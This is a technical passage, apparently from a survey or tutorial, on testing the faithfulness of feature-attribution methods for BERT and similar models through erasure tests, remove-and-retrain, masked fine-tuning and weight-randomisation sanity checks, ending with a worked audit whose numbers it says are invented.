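The score can fall because the model has lost information, or because the masked input is so unusual that the model handles it badly. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large the second effect can be. Their image classifier was right on 76.68% of ordinary photographs, but on only 0.5% after they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a uniform colour. A new network trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed was therefore still in the images, and the original network failed mainly because it had never seen images like these.

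The problem is milder for BERT because its pretraining data included [MASK], though at a low rate. In the example, the comprehensiveness test on one word leaves two of six words masked, and about one in six six-word stretches in BERT's training had at least two masks. The sufficiency test leaves five of six words masked, which happened in about one stretch in 7,500. For BERT, comprehensiveness measured by masking a small share of the words is therefore more trustworthy than sufficiency.

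Masking a large share of the words is harder to justify in long passages. A short stretch of BERT's training text may contain many masks by chance, but a 200-word passage with half its words masked practically never occurred in training.

The damage to a classifier's accuracy depends on how many words one removes. In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) deleted one word from each text they gave to fine-tuned BERT models, and accuracy fell by 1 to 5 percentage points on three datasets. When they deleted about half of the words at random, it fell by 16 to 26 points. Some of that larger fall reflects lost information, but the experiment cannot show how much.

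### Removing words and training again

Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy, ROAR ("remove and retrain"). They computed an attribution for every training and test image, replaced the highest-scoring pixels with the average colour, and trained new networks from scratch on the altered images. They did this for 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90% of the pixels, training five networks at each level. The lower the accuracy of the new networks, the more useful the removed pixels must have been.

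An artificial dataset shows why retraining matters. Only 4 of its 16 features carried information about the label, and the researchers used the worst possible ranking, removing the 12 useless features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly anyway, so the worst ranking looked informative. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until all 12 useless features, 75% of the total, were gone.

Hooker and colleagues found that, on photographs, plain gradients and Integrated Gradients did no better than a random ranking. SmoothGrad, with 15 noisy copies per image, did worse than a single gradient. A variant that squares each gradient before averaging did far better than random, as did one that takes the variance of the noisy gradients.

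The squared variant was the default in SmoothGrad's published code, so people may be using it without knowing. Squaring before averaging has much the same effect as taking norms before averaging. But this result is about images, and it contrasts with Ding and Koehn's agreement tests, where SmoothGrad did well on the Transformer only with the signed dot product.

ROAR may also be biased. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that it persistently favours blurry attribution maps, which makes it a questionable test of methods that smooth their attributions. The larger limitation is that ROAR measures the accuracy of newly trained networks, while the attributions were meant to explain the original one.

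Redundant information can also make a faithful attribution appear to fail. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of the review "The movie is great. I really liked it." A classifier may rely on "great" alone, in which case a faithful attribution highlights that word. After "great" is removed, however, the retrained classifier uses "liked" and stays accurate, as if "great" had been unimportant.

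Recursive ROAR masks the top 10% of tokens, retrains the model, computes new attributions on the retrained model, and masks the next 10%. If the attribution method is faithful, "liked" should rank among the top tokens in the second round. On the dataset with 16 features, Recursive ROAR matched the correct removal order, but plain ROAR did not.

To get one number from a whole curve, they divide two areas:

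relative area = (area between the random curve and the attribution's curve) / (area between the random curve and the fully masked score)

The sentence about the tired woman can illustrate the sum, though without retraining. The figures are the lead of "she" as more words disappear:

| Words masked | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 4 | 3.26 | 2.4 | 1.2 | −0.02 | −1 |
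| Order given by the attribution | 4 | 1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.8 | −1 |

Each step covers a fifth of the words. The area between the curves is 0.2 × (2.26 + 2.1 + 1.4 + 0.78) = 1.31. The area between the random curve and −1 is 2.67, so the relative area is 1.31 / 2.67 = 49%. A random ranking gets 0%, and one worse than random gets a negative value.

Madsen, Meade and colleagues applied the method to eight classification datasets, with an LSTM and with RoBERTa. These are the relative areas for RoBERTa on six of them, in percent:

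| Dataset | Gradient norm | Gradient × input | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST, short film reviews | 26.1 | 18.6 | 32.9 |
| IMDB, long film reviews | 25.4 | 16.9 | 35.1 |
| SNLI, whether one sentence follows from another | 50.7 | 41.0 | 56.7 |
| bAbI-1, questions about artificial stories | 64.2 | 52.1 | 48.2 |
| bAbI-2, the same with two relevant facts | 57.8 | 48.1 | 42.0 |
| bAbI-3, the same with three | 34.0 | 22.4 | −27.9 |

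Integrated Gradients was the best of the three methods on ordinary text and the worst on the artificial stories, although the bAbI-3 figures varied widely between training runs. Results also depended on the model. On SNLI, Integrated Gradients scored 56.7 with RoBERTa and −13.9 with the LSTM. Model performance usually fell most as the first 10 or 20% of tokens were masked, which suggests that the methods are better at identifying the most important words than at ranking the rest.

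Retraining also gives the model a new clue about the label. If an attribution method highlights "bad" in negative reviews, masking removes the word from those reviews but leaves it in positive ones, where it was not evidence for the label. The retrained model can then learn that a visible "bad" means a positive review. According to Madsen, Meade and colleagues, this leak can make a method look less faithful than it is, but cannot make it look more faithful.

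### Training the model to expect masks

Training a single model to handle masked inputs from the start avoids repeated retraining. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) did this by adding a copy of every text to its training batch with most of the copy's tokens randomly removed. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points over six datasets.

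Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, extended the idea to masking any share of the tokens. Their method, masked fine-tuning, left half of each batch intact. For each text in the other half, they drew a masking rate between 0 and 100% and masked that share of its tokens at random. They trained RoBERTa this way on 16 classification datasets and found no loss of accuracy on unmasked text, though training could take about twice as long. On two of the artificial story datasets, some runs of the large version of RoBERTa failed to converge.

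Two checks tested whether masked texts had become familiar to the model. In the first, every token was masked, and a classifier should still do at least as well as one that always picks the most common class. Ordinary fine-tuning failed this check and masked fine-tuning passed it. The second compared the model's internal vectors for texts masked according to each attribution with those for randomly masked texts. The vectors consistently looked normal only after masked fine-tuning. This kind of statistical test can detect unfamiliar inputs but cannot prove that none remain.

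They then ran the erasure test on nine attribution measures, computing the attribution afresh after each 10% of tokens. The table gives the area between the random curve and each method's curve for RoBERTa-base, without the division by the largest possible area:

| Measure | Film reviews (SST2) | Story questions (bAbI-2) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 12.2 | 28.5 |
| Gradient, L1 norm | 12.1 | 28.5 |
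| Gradient × input, absolute | 7.1 | 27.3 |
| Gradient × input, signed | −3.7 | 19.7 |
| Integrated Gradients, absolute | 13.7 | 29.1 |
| Integrated Gradients, signed | 31.8 | 40.3 |
| Leave-one-out, absolute | 16.6 | 28.5 |
| Leave-one-out, signed | 51.6 | 40.2 |
| Beam search | 56.4 | 41.1 |

Beam search looks for the masking order that most harms the model's predictions. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar conclude that masking-based methods are generally the most faithful. The results on film reviews clearly support this, but on the story questions signed Integrated Gradients did as well as leave-one-out.

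Keeping the signs of the attribution scores made as much difference as the choice between gradients and masking. A signed ranking removes words that support the answer and keeps those that oppose it, which can push the model towards the wrong class, whereas an absolute ranking removes both. Signed Integrated Gradients therefore beat absolute leave-one-out on both datasets. But signs help only if they are correct, and gradient × input did worse with them than without.

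The masking methods also succeed partly because leave-one-out measures the same thing as the test and beam search directly optimises the test result.

### Masking in proportion to the score

The tests so far use only the ranking of the words. If one method gives "woman" 0.9 and "tired" 0.1 while another gives them 0.51 and 0.49, masking the top two words yields the same result for both. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, take the size of the scores into account by masking parts of each word's embedding. They scale the attributions to between 0 and 1 and, for a word with score a, set each component of the embedding to zero with probability a. A score of 0.9 zeroes about 691 of BERT's 768 components, and a score of 0.1 zeroes about 77. They use this masking to measure soft comprehensiveness, and for soft sufficiency they keep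 each component with probability a.

They judged these measures by how often each one rated a real attribution above random scores for the same text. Over four classification tasks with BERT, RoBERTa and SciBERT (a BERT trained on scientific papers), and five attribution methods, the results were:

| Measure | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Masking whole words | 0.394 | 0.349 |
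| Soft masking | 0.529 | 0.462 |

Soft masking did better in both columns, but random guessing would choose the real attribution half the time. The figures below 0.5 may be partly due to ties, which count as failures and are more common because the measures set negative values to zero. The comparison also assumes that the real attributions are more faithful than random ones, which is what an erasure test is meant to check.

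Soft masking is meant to keep inputs closer to those the model was trained on. This is doubtful for a pretrained BERT, which was trained with [MASK] tokens but not with embeddings missing most of their components. Soft masking resembles dropout, which sets random components to zero during training, but dropout usually removes a much smaller share of them.

In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) found a more basic flaw in a version of these measures for text generators. The attribution scores determine how much of the text is kept, so a method whose scores are generally high keeps more text and looks better on sufficiency. On long film reviews with a Llama model, random scores kept 80 words on average, while plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and DeepLift kept about 18 to 21. Random scores therefore got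 a soft sufficiency of 0.132, compared with 0.087 for plain gradients and 0.089 for Integrated Gradients.

To correct this, they raise each of a method's scores to a power α, chosen so that the average equals a fixed target. For example, five words with scores of 0.81, 0.25, 0.16, 0.09 and 0.04 average 0.27. With α = 0.5, the scores become 0.9, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, and average 0.46. The order stays the same, and any other method adjusted to an average of 0.46 keeps the same expected share of the text. They repeat the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and compute the area under the resulting curve.

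After the correction, random scores had the lowest average sufficiency on both of the 7- to 8-billion-parameter models in the main comparison, Llama and Mistral. Comprehensiveness still separated the methods poorly, averaging 0.499 for both random scores and Integrated Gradients and 0.490 for plain gradients on one of the two models. Soft masking on BERT needs the same correction because a gradient norm and a signed dot product can produce very different average scores after rescaling.

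### Replacing words instead of hiding them

Another way to avoid strange inputs is to replace the highlighted words with ordinary ones. In *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) trained a second language model, the editor, to fill gaps in a text so that the result fits a given label. They then masked the 10% of tokens that an attribution ranked highest, had the editor fill the gaps to fit the classifier's second choice, and checked whether the classifier changed its answer. If it did not, they increased the share in steps of 10 percentage points, up to 50%. They rated an attribution as better when masking a smaller share was enough to change the answer.

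The classifier was Gemma-2b, a left-to-right model, either fine-tuned for each task or in a general instruction-following version. An altered text was flagged as unusual if the classifier found it more improbable than 99% of the originals. For the instruction-following model, 93 to 99% of short film reviews were flagged when words were replaced with a mask token, compared with 1 to 11% with the editors' replacements. For the fine-tuned version, the figure was at most about 2% with every replacement method.

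The average share of tokens needed for short film reviews, with the smallest editor, was as follows:

| Attribution | Fine-tuned | Instruction-following |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L1 norm | 33.5% | 41.4% |
| Erasing each token in turn | 35.5% | 40.8% |
| Gradient × input | 40.5% | 42.9% |
| Integrated Gradients | 45.7% | 44.7% |
| Random | 44.6% | 44.8% |

Texts that never changed class count as 50%, which narrows the differences between methods. Integrated Gradients was no better than random here, but it was run with only five steps and a zero baseline, so this was a weak test of the method. On news articles, no method consistently beat random with the instruction-following model.

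Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh designed the test for left-to-right models and say that masking tends to work well for masked language models. Their replacements can also measure the influence of a new word rather than how much the classifier used the original. For example, if an editor replaces "film" with "terrible", a review can turn negative even if the classifier never used "film". For a single known cue, swapping it in a minimal pair gives more control.

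BERT can be used to fill the gaps left by masked words, which it was trained to do. Pham and colleagues examined an attribution method called Input Marginalization that takes this approach. To score a word, it masks the word and averages the classifier's output over BERT's candidates for the gap, weighted by BERT's probabilities.

The trouble is that BERT often puts the original word back. In "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff", it gives "hot" a probability of 0.9997. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the classifier's confidence is 0.9 with "hot" and 0.1 with any other word. The average over BERT's suggestions is then

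0.9997 × 0.9 + 0.0003 × 0.1 = 0.8998

The confidence appears to fall by only 0.0002, although replacing "hot" with any other word would lower it by 0.8. Predictable words therefore get scores near zero no matter how much the classifier relies on them. This affects many words, because BERT guessed the missing word correctly 49% to 65% of the time, depending on the dataset.

Pham and colleagues also found that an erasure test favours attributions that remove words in the same way as the test. They compared Input Marginalization with leave-one-out by deletion on BERT classifiers. In the table, lower values are better, because they mean that confidence fell faster:

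| Dataset and how the test removes words | Input Marginalization | Leave-one-out by deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, deletion | 0.473 | 0.424 |
| Film reviews, replacement by BERT | 0.492 | 0.507 |
| Sentence pairs, deletion | 0.391 | 0.251 |
| Sentence pairs, replacement by BERT | 0.282 | 0.333 |

On both datasets, the method that scores better depends on the test. Under ROAR, the two methods hardly differed. The same caution applies to Madsen, Reddy and Chandar's results, where leave-one-out and the test both use [MASK], and to Integrated Gradients with a [MASK] baseline. A fairer comparison would remove words in at least two ways and report the results for each.

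### Scores from different models

Some researchers have used erasure tests to compare models, on the theory that a model with higher scores is more interpretable. Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023), in *Robust Infidelity*, showed why this fails. They ranked tokens with Integrated Gradients and replaced them one at a time with [UNK] until the classifier changed its answer. Their score, called fidelity, is 100% minus the average share of tokens they had to replace. For Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or harmless, two classifiers of nearly equal quality got very different scores:

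| | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 90.3 | 90.7 |
| Fidelity | 30.4% | 11.8% |
| Texts that never changed class | 9% | 86% |

A text that never changes class is scored as if all of its tokens had to be replaced, which accounts for nearly all of RoBERTa's low score. Working backwards from the table, the 14% of RoBERTa texts that did change needed only about 16% of their tokens replaced, compared with about 67% for BERT. Leaving out the texts that never changed would reverse the order of the two models, but they would then be compared on different sets of texts.

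About 91% of the comments were harmless, and removing words from a harmless comment does not make it toxic. The model's prediction arguably should stay the same for these comments, so the large number of unchanged predictions is not due to a flaw in the attribution.

Masked inputs can also produce erratic scores. In a film review excerpt, "The beautiful images and solemn words", replacing "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" lowered the probability of a positive review from 99.1% to 71.7%. Replacing "The" and "and" as well raised it to 94.8%. Crothers and colleagues found that replacing just two important tokens in a short review moved the model's internal representation of it far from those of ordinary texts. A model's output on such inputs depends on details of its training that have little to do with how it reads normal sentences.

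They conclude that erasure scores can be used to compare attribution methods on one model, but not to compare models. A SmoothGrad score of 0.4 on BERT and 0.3 on RoBERTa would therefore not show that SmoothGrad explains BERT better. One could still report that SmoothGrad beat Integrated Gradients on both models.

### When the output is itself a masked word

Recursive ROAR, masked fine-tuning, both studies of soft masking, the counterfactual test, and the work of Crothers, Pham and their colleagues are all comparisons on text, but none had a model fill in a blank or included SmoothGrad. Only Hooker and colleagues tested SmoothGrad, and they used photographs. The replacement test by Mohebbi and colleagues is the closest to an erasure test for masked words, but it did not include SmoothGrad either.

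Masking a word in a classifier's input only removes information, but when the model is predicting a masked word, each additional mask also adds another blank like the one being predicted.

Masking "keys" in "The keys to the cabinet [MASK] on the table" removes the subject's number from BERT's input, but it also removes information about what kind of thing is on the table. Verbs such as "sat" or "stood" may then become more likely, which would lower the probability of "are" for reasons unrelated to number. The contrastive score removes much of this effect.

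BERT may also restore the hidden word internally. It learned to predict all masked tokens in a single pass, so the vector at a newly masked position represents a guess about the missing word, and other positions can attend to that vector. In "The [MASK] said that her head hurt and that [MASK] was tired", the vector at the first blank may pick up the information "female" from "her" and pass it to the second blank. The lead of "she" would then hardly fall, much as predictable words seemed unimportant in the study by Pham and colleagues. This explanation is based on BERT's design, and those experiments did not test it.

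The same forward pass also gives BERT's prediction at the new blank, so checking whether BERT can work out the masked word takes little extra computation. If "woman" is still the top candidate there, or if nearly all the likely candidates are female, a small fall in the score does not show that "woman" was unimportant, because BERT may simply have worked the word out.

Piskorz and colleagues found that extra blanks can themselves worsen performance in diffusion models. Comparing with random masking corrects for the number of blanks, but not for their positions. Masking the words next to the original blank may be more disruptive than masking distant ones, so an attribution that simply favours nearby words could beat the random ranking. A second comparison, with masking the words nearest the original blank first, would reveal this.

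When BERT splits a word into pieces, every piece needs a mask. If only the "gr" of "greasiest" were masked, the remaining pieces would reveal the word. But three masks in a row still indicate that the missing word is long or rare. Replacing the whole word with a single [MASK] hides its length but shifts the position of every later token. Using test sentences whose important words are single tokens avoids having to choose between these two methods.

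The result also depends on which word the model prefers when the input is masked. In the five-word example, "he" led by 1 logit when everything was masked. Masking the cues can therefore change "she" to "he" in a sentence about a woman, but will leave "he" in first place in a sentence about a man. A test that counts only changed predictions would rate the attributions for the second sentence as failures, just as it did for harmless comments. Measuring the fall in the contrastive score removes the threshold, but the score for "he" still has less room to fall. It is therefore best to use equal numbers of both kinds of sentence and report their results separately.

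Masked fine-tuning would be easy to adapt by continuing BERT's pretraining instead of training a classifier, with a masking share drawn at random between 0 and 100% for each text. iLLaDA was trained with such random shares from the start. Tests that hide most of a sentence would then be more reliable, but this would produce a new model whose attributions could differ from those of the original BERT. For an unmodified BERT, masking one or two words at a time is safer.

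## Randomising the model as a sanity check

Whereas an erasure test alters the sentence, a randomisation test keeps the sentence, replaces the model's learned weights with random numbers, and computes the attribution again. If the heat map for "The woman said that [MASK] was tired" looks the same after BERT's weights are randomised, it cannot be showing how the trained weights process "woman".

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned this idea into two tests for image classifiers. They were worried that some attribution maps look very much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in an image. An edge detector involves no trained model, so its output cannot explain one, however convincing it looks.

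### Scrambled weights and shuffled labels

In the weight test, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of the layer nearest the output with random numbers and computed the map again. They then did the same with the next layer down, and continued until they had replaced all the learned weights. They also randomised individual layers while leaving the others intact.

The label test trains a new network on images with shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of the labels. This network can only guess the labels of new images. If its attribution maps look like those of a network trained on the correct labels, the maps reveal nothing about how images relate to their labels.

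They ran the tests on a large network for photographs and small ones for pictures of digits and clothing:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Passed |
| GradCAM (uses gradients at the last convolutional layer) | Passed |
| SmoothGrad | Changed substantially with shuffled labels |
| Gradient × input, Integrated Gradients | Signs changed, but the outline of the object stayed visible |
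| Guided Backpropagation (drops negative gradients on the way back) | Failed |
| Guided GradCAM (combines the two) | Failed |

SmoothGrad's sensitivity to randomisation is unsurprising, because it averages gradients, which depend on the weights. For a linear model, SmoothGrad returns exactly the weights, so randomising them changes the whole map.

The results for gradient × input and Integrated Gradients depended on how Adebayo and colleagues measured similarity. When they used absolute attribution values, the rank correlation between maps from the original and randomised models stayed high, but when they kept the signs, it dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

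### Why the input shows through

Sundararajan and Taly (2018), who had helped to develop Integrated Gradients, defended it in *A Note about*, a reply to an early version of this work. About 80% of the pixels in a typical digit image are black. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives these pixels a score of zero for any network, and the shared zeros inflate the rank correlation between maps. Two maps that are random except for zeros in the same half of the pixels already have a correlation above 0.8.

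When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation between absolute scores before and after randomising the model fell to about 0.4. It fell no further because Integrated Gradients multiplies by the input, which randomisation does not change. When they kept the signs of the scores, the correlation fell to zero.

Special tokens can also inflate the rank correlation in BERT. If the baseline for Integrated Gradients replaces every token except [CLS] and [SEP] with [MASK], three of the nine tokens in "The woman said that [MASK] was tired" always score zero because they are the same in the input and the baseline. The expected rank correlation between two models' absolute scores is then 0.70, even if the scores of the six context words are random. It is zero if the three special tokens are excluded.

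Unchanged word embeddings can also keep gradient × input scores similar. The score of token i is

g_i · x_i = (length of g_i) × (length of x_i) × (cosine of the angle between them)

Scrambling the layers changes the gradient g_i but not the embedding x_i. Suppose the scrambled model's gradients point in random directions and are about equally long for all words. A word with a long embedding then tends to get a large score, positive or negative, in every scrambled model. A word whose embedding is twice as long as another's gets the larger absolute score 70% of the time, and one whose embedding is a fifth longer does so 56% of the time. If words are ranked by signed score instead, the word with the longer embedding ranks higher half the time, as it should.

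Gradient norms have a related problem, because BERT's shorter input vectors get larger gradients even when the layers above are random.

### From images to text

In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) computed Integrated Gradients with and without multiplication by the input, for an image classifier and for a BERT model fine-tuned on short film reviews. On images, the maps from networks with randomised weights resembled the originals about twice as much with the multiplication as without it. On text, median cosine similarities and rank correlations with the originals were close to zero for both versions.

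They attribute the difference to how words are scored. A pixel's score directly reflects its brightness, so the image remains visible in the scores. A word's score sums products over hundreds of embedding components, and the positive and negative products largely cancel. An embedding also has no visible outline that a reader could recognise.

This is encouraging for signed scores on BERT, but the evidence is limited. Kokhlikyan and colleagues illustrated the text result with single reviews and a set of ten. Individual rank correlations varied widely around the median. They scrambled the classifier and the encoder layers but not the embeddings, and they did not test SmoothGrad on text. They also trained a classifier on shuffled labels, and its maps looked quite different from the original ones.

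Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, did include SmoothGrad, and their results are less reassuring. They used BERT, RoBERTa and smaller distilled versions of both on four classification datasets. For each combination, they compared a trained classifier with two others:

- a classifier trained in the same way, but with different random starting weights in the classification layers
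- the first classifier with its classification layers scrambled after training

They took the top-scored quarter of the tokens from each model and divided the number of tokens in both sets by the number in either. Two random choices would overlap by about 14%. The averages over all 16 combinations were:

| Method | Two trained classifiers | Trained and scrambled |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 68% | 69% |
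| SmoothGrad | 67% | 64% |
| Integrated Gradients | 56% | 50% |
| SHAP | 65% | 29% |

The two trained classifiers gave the same answer on 88 to 98% of texts, but their attributions still differed. An overlap of 67% means that they share about four of every five top tokens. The overlap was much lower on some texts. For example, two classifiers rated the same film review as positive, but their top six tokens had only "at" and "yarn" in common.

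As with Ding and Koehn's distilled networks, the attribution method may not be the cause of such disagreement. More worryingly, for gradient norms and SmoothGrad, attributions from a randomised classifier resembled those from the trained one about as much as attributions from a second trained classifier did.

The randomisation was mild, however. Zafar and colleagues randomised only the classification layers, and they had fine-tuned at most the last two encoder layers, so nearly all of BERT was the same in all three models. They also reduced every gradient to its L2 norm, which discards the signs that SHAP scores keep. This may partly explain why the SHAP scores changed so much more. SmoothGrad used only ten noisy copies, and at the lowest of the four noise levels tried, it was almost identical to the plain gradient.

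Zafar and colleagues also ran an erasure test on the scrambled classifiers. With BERT on short film reviews, replacing words in SmoothGrad's order changed the scrambled classifier's answer after 41% of tokens had been replaced on average, compared with 49% in random order. They count this against SmoothGrad because the classifier has learned nothing in its final layers. But even a scrambled classifier reacts to some words more than others, and a faithful method should find those words. The result does show that beating a random order is no evidence that the highlighted words matter for the task.

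### Running the check on masked predictions

None of these experiments had a model fill in a blank, but one can adapt the weight test to BERT-base as follows:

1. Choose several hundred sentences with a cue and a distractor in which swapping the cue reverses BERT's prediction. Compute the attributions for the contrastive score.
2. Compute SmoothGrad again with new noise, and correlate the two rankings. This gives the highest similarity one can expect between any two runs.
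3. Scramble the prediction head, then layer 12, then layer 11, and so on down to layer 1. Scramble the embeddings last.
4. After each step, compute the attributions again for the same contrastive score, even if BERT now prefers some other word.
5. Compute the rank correlation with the original scores over the context words only, once with signs and once with absolute values. Report the figures that include special tokens separately.
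6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with at least 20 sets of random weights.

BERT uses the same table of vectors to embed input words and to represent the candidates it compares with the blank. Scrambling the vectors for "she" and "he" in the output head would therefore change their input embeddings too. Step 3 should start by scrambling only the small layer that transforms the blank's vector before this comparison.

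The size of the random weights also matters. BERT's standard starting weights have a standard deviation of only 0.02. By a rough calculation, a layer with such weights adds an update about a third as long as its input vector, so much of the signal passes through unchanged. Shuffling the trained weights within each matrix destroys what they encode but keeps their size.

A single sentence provides little evidence, because with six context words the rank correlation between two random orders typically lies about 0.45 away from zero in either direction. Averaging over sentences reduces this chance variation, but one set of random weights may affect all sentences from the same template similarly, so step 6 is necessary.

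Once all the layers are random, the average signed correlation should be close to zero. A value of 0.5 would be alarming, because the randomised model's explanations would then match the original's better than many methods' explanations match each other. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a study of six methods in which the median rank correlation between different methods' explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

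If only the absolute scores remain similar, and the similarity disappears when the embeddings are scrambled too, the lengths of the embeddings are a likely cause. Any similarity that remains after this step suggests that the method favours certain positions regardless of the model, or that there is an error in the code. Another useful check is to count how often the cue still ranks first. In a sentence with six context words, a scrambled model should rank it first about one time in six.

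For the label test, we can fine-tune one copy of BERT on masked pronouns with the correct answers and another with shuffled answers. The second model in the earlier planted-cue experiment is a similar control.

### Why passing proves little

A method that assigns random scores passes the weight test perfectly, because its scores for the original and the scrambled model are unrelated. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) proved a version of this for a common measure of image similarity and argued that the test favours methods with noisy maps. They found that Guided Backpropagation did worse than three gradient-based methods on the weight test, but clearly better when they covered the highlighted parts of an image and measured the effect on the prediction.

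Step 2 of the procedure detects pure noise, because two sets of random scores also disagree with each other, but it doesn't detect a method that is consistently wrong. For example, reversing the sign of every gradient × input score makes "woman" count against "she" whenever it should count in favour. The reversed scores change with the weights exactly as much as the correct ones, so they get the same test result.

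A faithful method can also appear to fail this check. If the lower layers filter out a word, it cannot affect the output, whatever the layers above do. A faithful attribution should then give the word a low score both before and after the upper layers are scrambled. Binder and colleagues scrambled a single late layer in an image network with residual connections. The network's scores for the 1,000 classes remained clearly correlated with the original ones, so the attribution map should have stayed similar too. BERT also has residual connections, so one should check how much the contrastive scores have changed before expecting the attributions to change.

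Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show whether scrambling the model changes a method's attributions at all, but should not be used to rank the methods that pass. They add that scrambling from the bottom up might behave differently, because it removes the strongly activated features that otherwise continue to dominate the attribution map. If BERT's embeddings were scrambled first, the trained layers above could no longer identify any of the words.

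The choice of similarity measure can also change the result. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) found higher similarity with Pearson correlation than with rank correlation on the same randomised image model. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) proposes two modified tests, one that averages over several samples to reduce noise and one that avoids measuring similarity between maps.

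Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, showed that the task also affects the result. A picture of a digit contains only the digit, so even a random network may highlight it. They therefore combined pictures of two objects, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from a chosen group. Guided Backpropagation then highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both objects for the random one. It had failed the original test, but both it and the plain gradient passed this one. Yona and Greenfeld concluded that the test may be too weak to separate methods. For masked words, a distractor in the sentence serves as the second object.

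### Randomised models as a null hypothesis

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), released in December of that year, proposes using randomised models as a statistical baseline. The title refers to a brain-imaging study that found apparent responses to photographs of people in a dead salmon, because the analysis had not corrected for the large number of comparisons. The null hypothesis is that a randomised network would produce an equally good result. One applies the same method to the trained model and to B randomised ones, gives each a score T, and computes

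p = (1 + number of randomised models with T at least as high as the trained model's) / (B + 1)

Suppose the cue outranks the distractor in 85% of agreement sentences for the trained BERT. If none of 20 scrambled models reaches 85%, p is 1/21, or 0.048. If two of them do, p is 3/21, or 0.14, and the 85% is weak evidence that the ranking depends on what BERT has learned.

A randomly initialised model can be a much harder baseline to beat than chance. *Dead Salmons* reports an experiment in which linear classifiers predicted the sentiment of film reviews from BERT-base's internal vectors. The classifiers beat chance at every layer, but no layer's results were statistically distinguishable from those of 100 randomly initialised BERTs. Random layers still pass on a lot of information about which words are present.

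What a randomisation test measures depends on which parts of the model keep their trained weights. Randomising the layers but keeping the embeddings tests whether a result goes beyond what the embeddings contain. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) illustrates how much the embeddings can contain. In left-to-right Pythia models, automatic ratings of how explainable internal features are were similar for trained and randomised networks. The ratings fell almost to chance when random vectors replaced the token embeddings.

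For attributions, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests using as T the correlation between a model's attribution scores and the measured effects of interventions on that same model. If the interventions are single-word masks, scoring words by masking each one in turn gives a correlation of 1 in the trained BERT and in every random one, so the p-value is 1. A faithful method is faithful to random models too, so this version of the test checks whether the trained model is easier to explain than a random one.

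The test would be more useful here if it correlated every model's attributions, including those from the scrambled models, with the effects measured in the trained BERT. Attribution by masking each word in turn then scores 1 for the trained model and normally less for the scrambled ones. An attribution map that ignores the weights gets the same score for every model, so its p-value is 1. Random attributions reach p < 0.05 no more than about one time in twenty. Reversing the signs of a good attribution gives a negative correlation, which the scrambled models will usually exceed.

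## Running the tests together and reporting the result

A method can pass one test and fail another, so it makes sense to run all of them on the same sentences. The audit below does this for SmoothGrad on BERT-base. All the numbers in it are invented.

Suppose we collect 200 sentences such as "The girl whom a friend had photographed at the ballet school admired [MASK]". Half require "herself" and half "himself". Each has twelve context words, and only one of these, the cue, shows the person's gender. We use SmoothGrad with the signed dot product to explain the contrastive score for the correct pronoun against the other one.

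SmoothGrad ranks the cue first in 150 (83%) of the 180 sentences BERT gets right. A random ranking would put it first in 15. Masking SmoothGrad's top word lowers the contrastive score by 2.1 logits on average, compared with 0.4 for a random word. We also scramble BERT's weights 20 times, and the cue never comes first in more than 14% of sentences. That gives a p-value of 1/21, so SmoothGrad has passed every test up to this point.

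Next we replace the cue, for example changing "girl" to "boy", and run BERT again. Its prediction changes in only 120 of the 180 sentences. In the other 60 it stays the same, perhaps because "ballet" affects the prediction more than "girl" does.

| Ranking | Cue first, answer changes (120 sentences) | Cue first, answer stays (60 sentences) |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 102 (85%) | 48 (80%) |
| Masking each word in turn | 108 (90%) | 15 (25%) |
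| Noun nearest the blank | 50 (42%) | 25 (42%) |
| Random word | 10 (8%) | 5 (8%) |
| The only gendered word | 120 (100%) | 60 (100%) |

SmoothGrad ranks the cue first almost as often when the swap leaves BERT's answer unchanged as when the swap changes it. The swap changes the answer in 67% of all the sentences and in 68% of the 150 where SmoothGrad ranks the cue first, so we learn practically nothing from the map about whether the swap matters. When we mask each word in turn instead, the swap changes the answer in 88% of the sentences where the cue ranks first and 21% of those where it doesn't. A high pass rate proves little, since a dictionary lookup that never runs BERT gets 100% (last row of the table).

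The good erasure result was an average over two different groups of examples. Masking SmoothGrad's top word lowers the score by 2.9 logits where the swap changes the answer, but by only 0.5 where it doesn't, which is barely more than masking a random word does.

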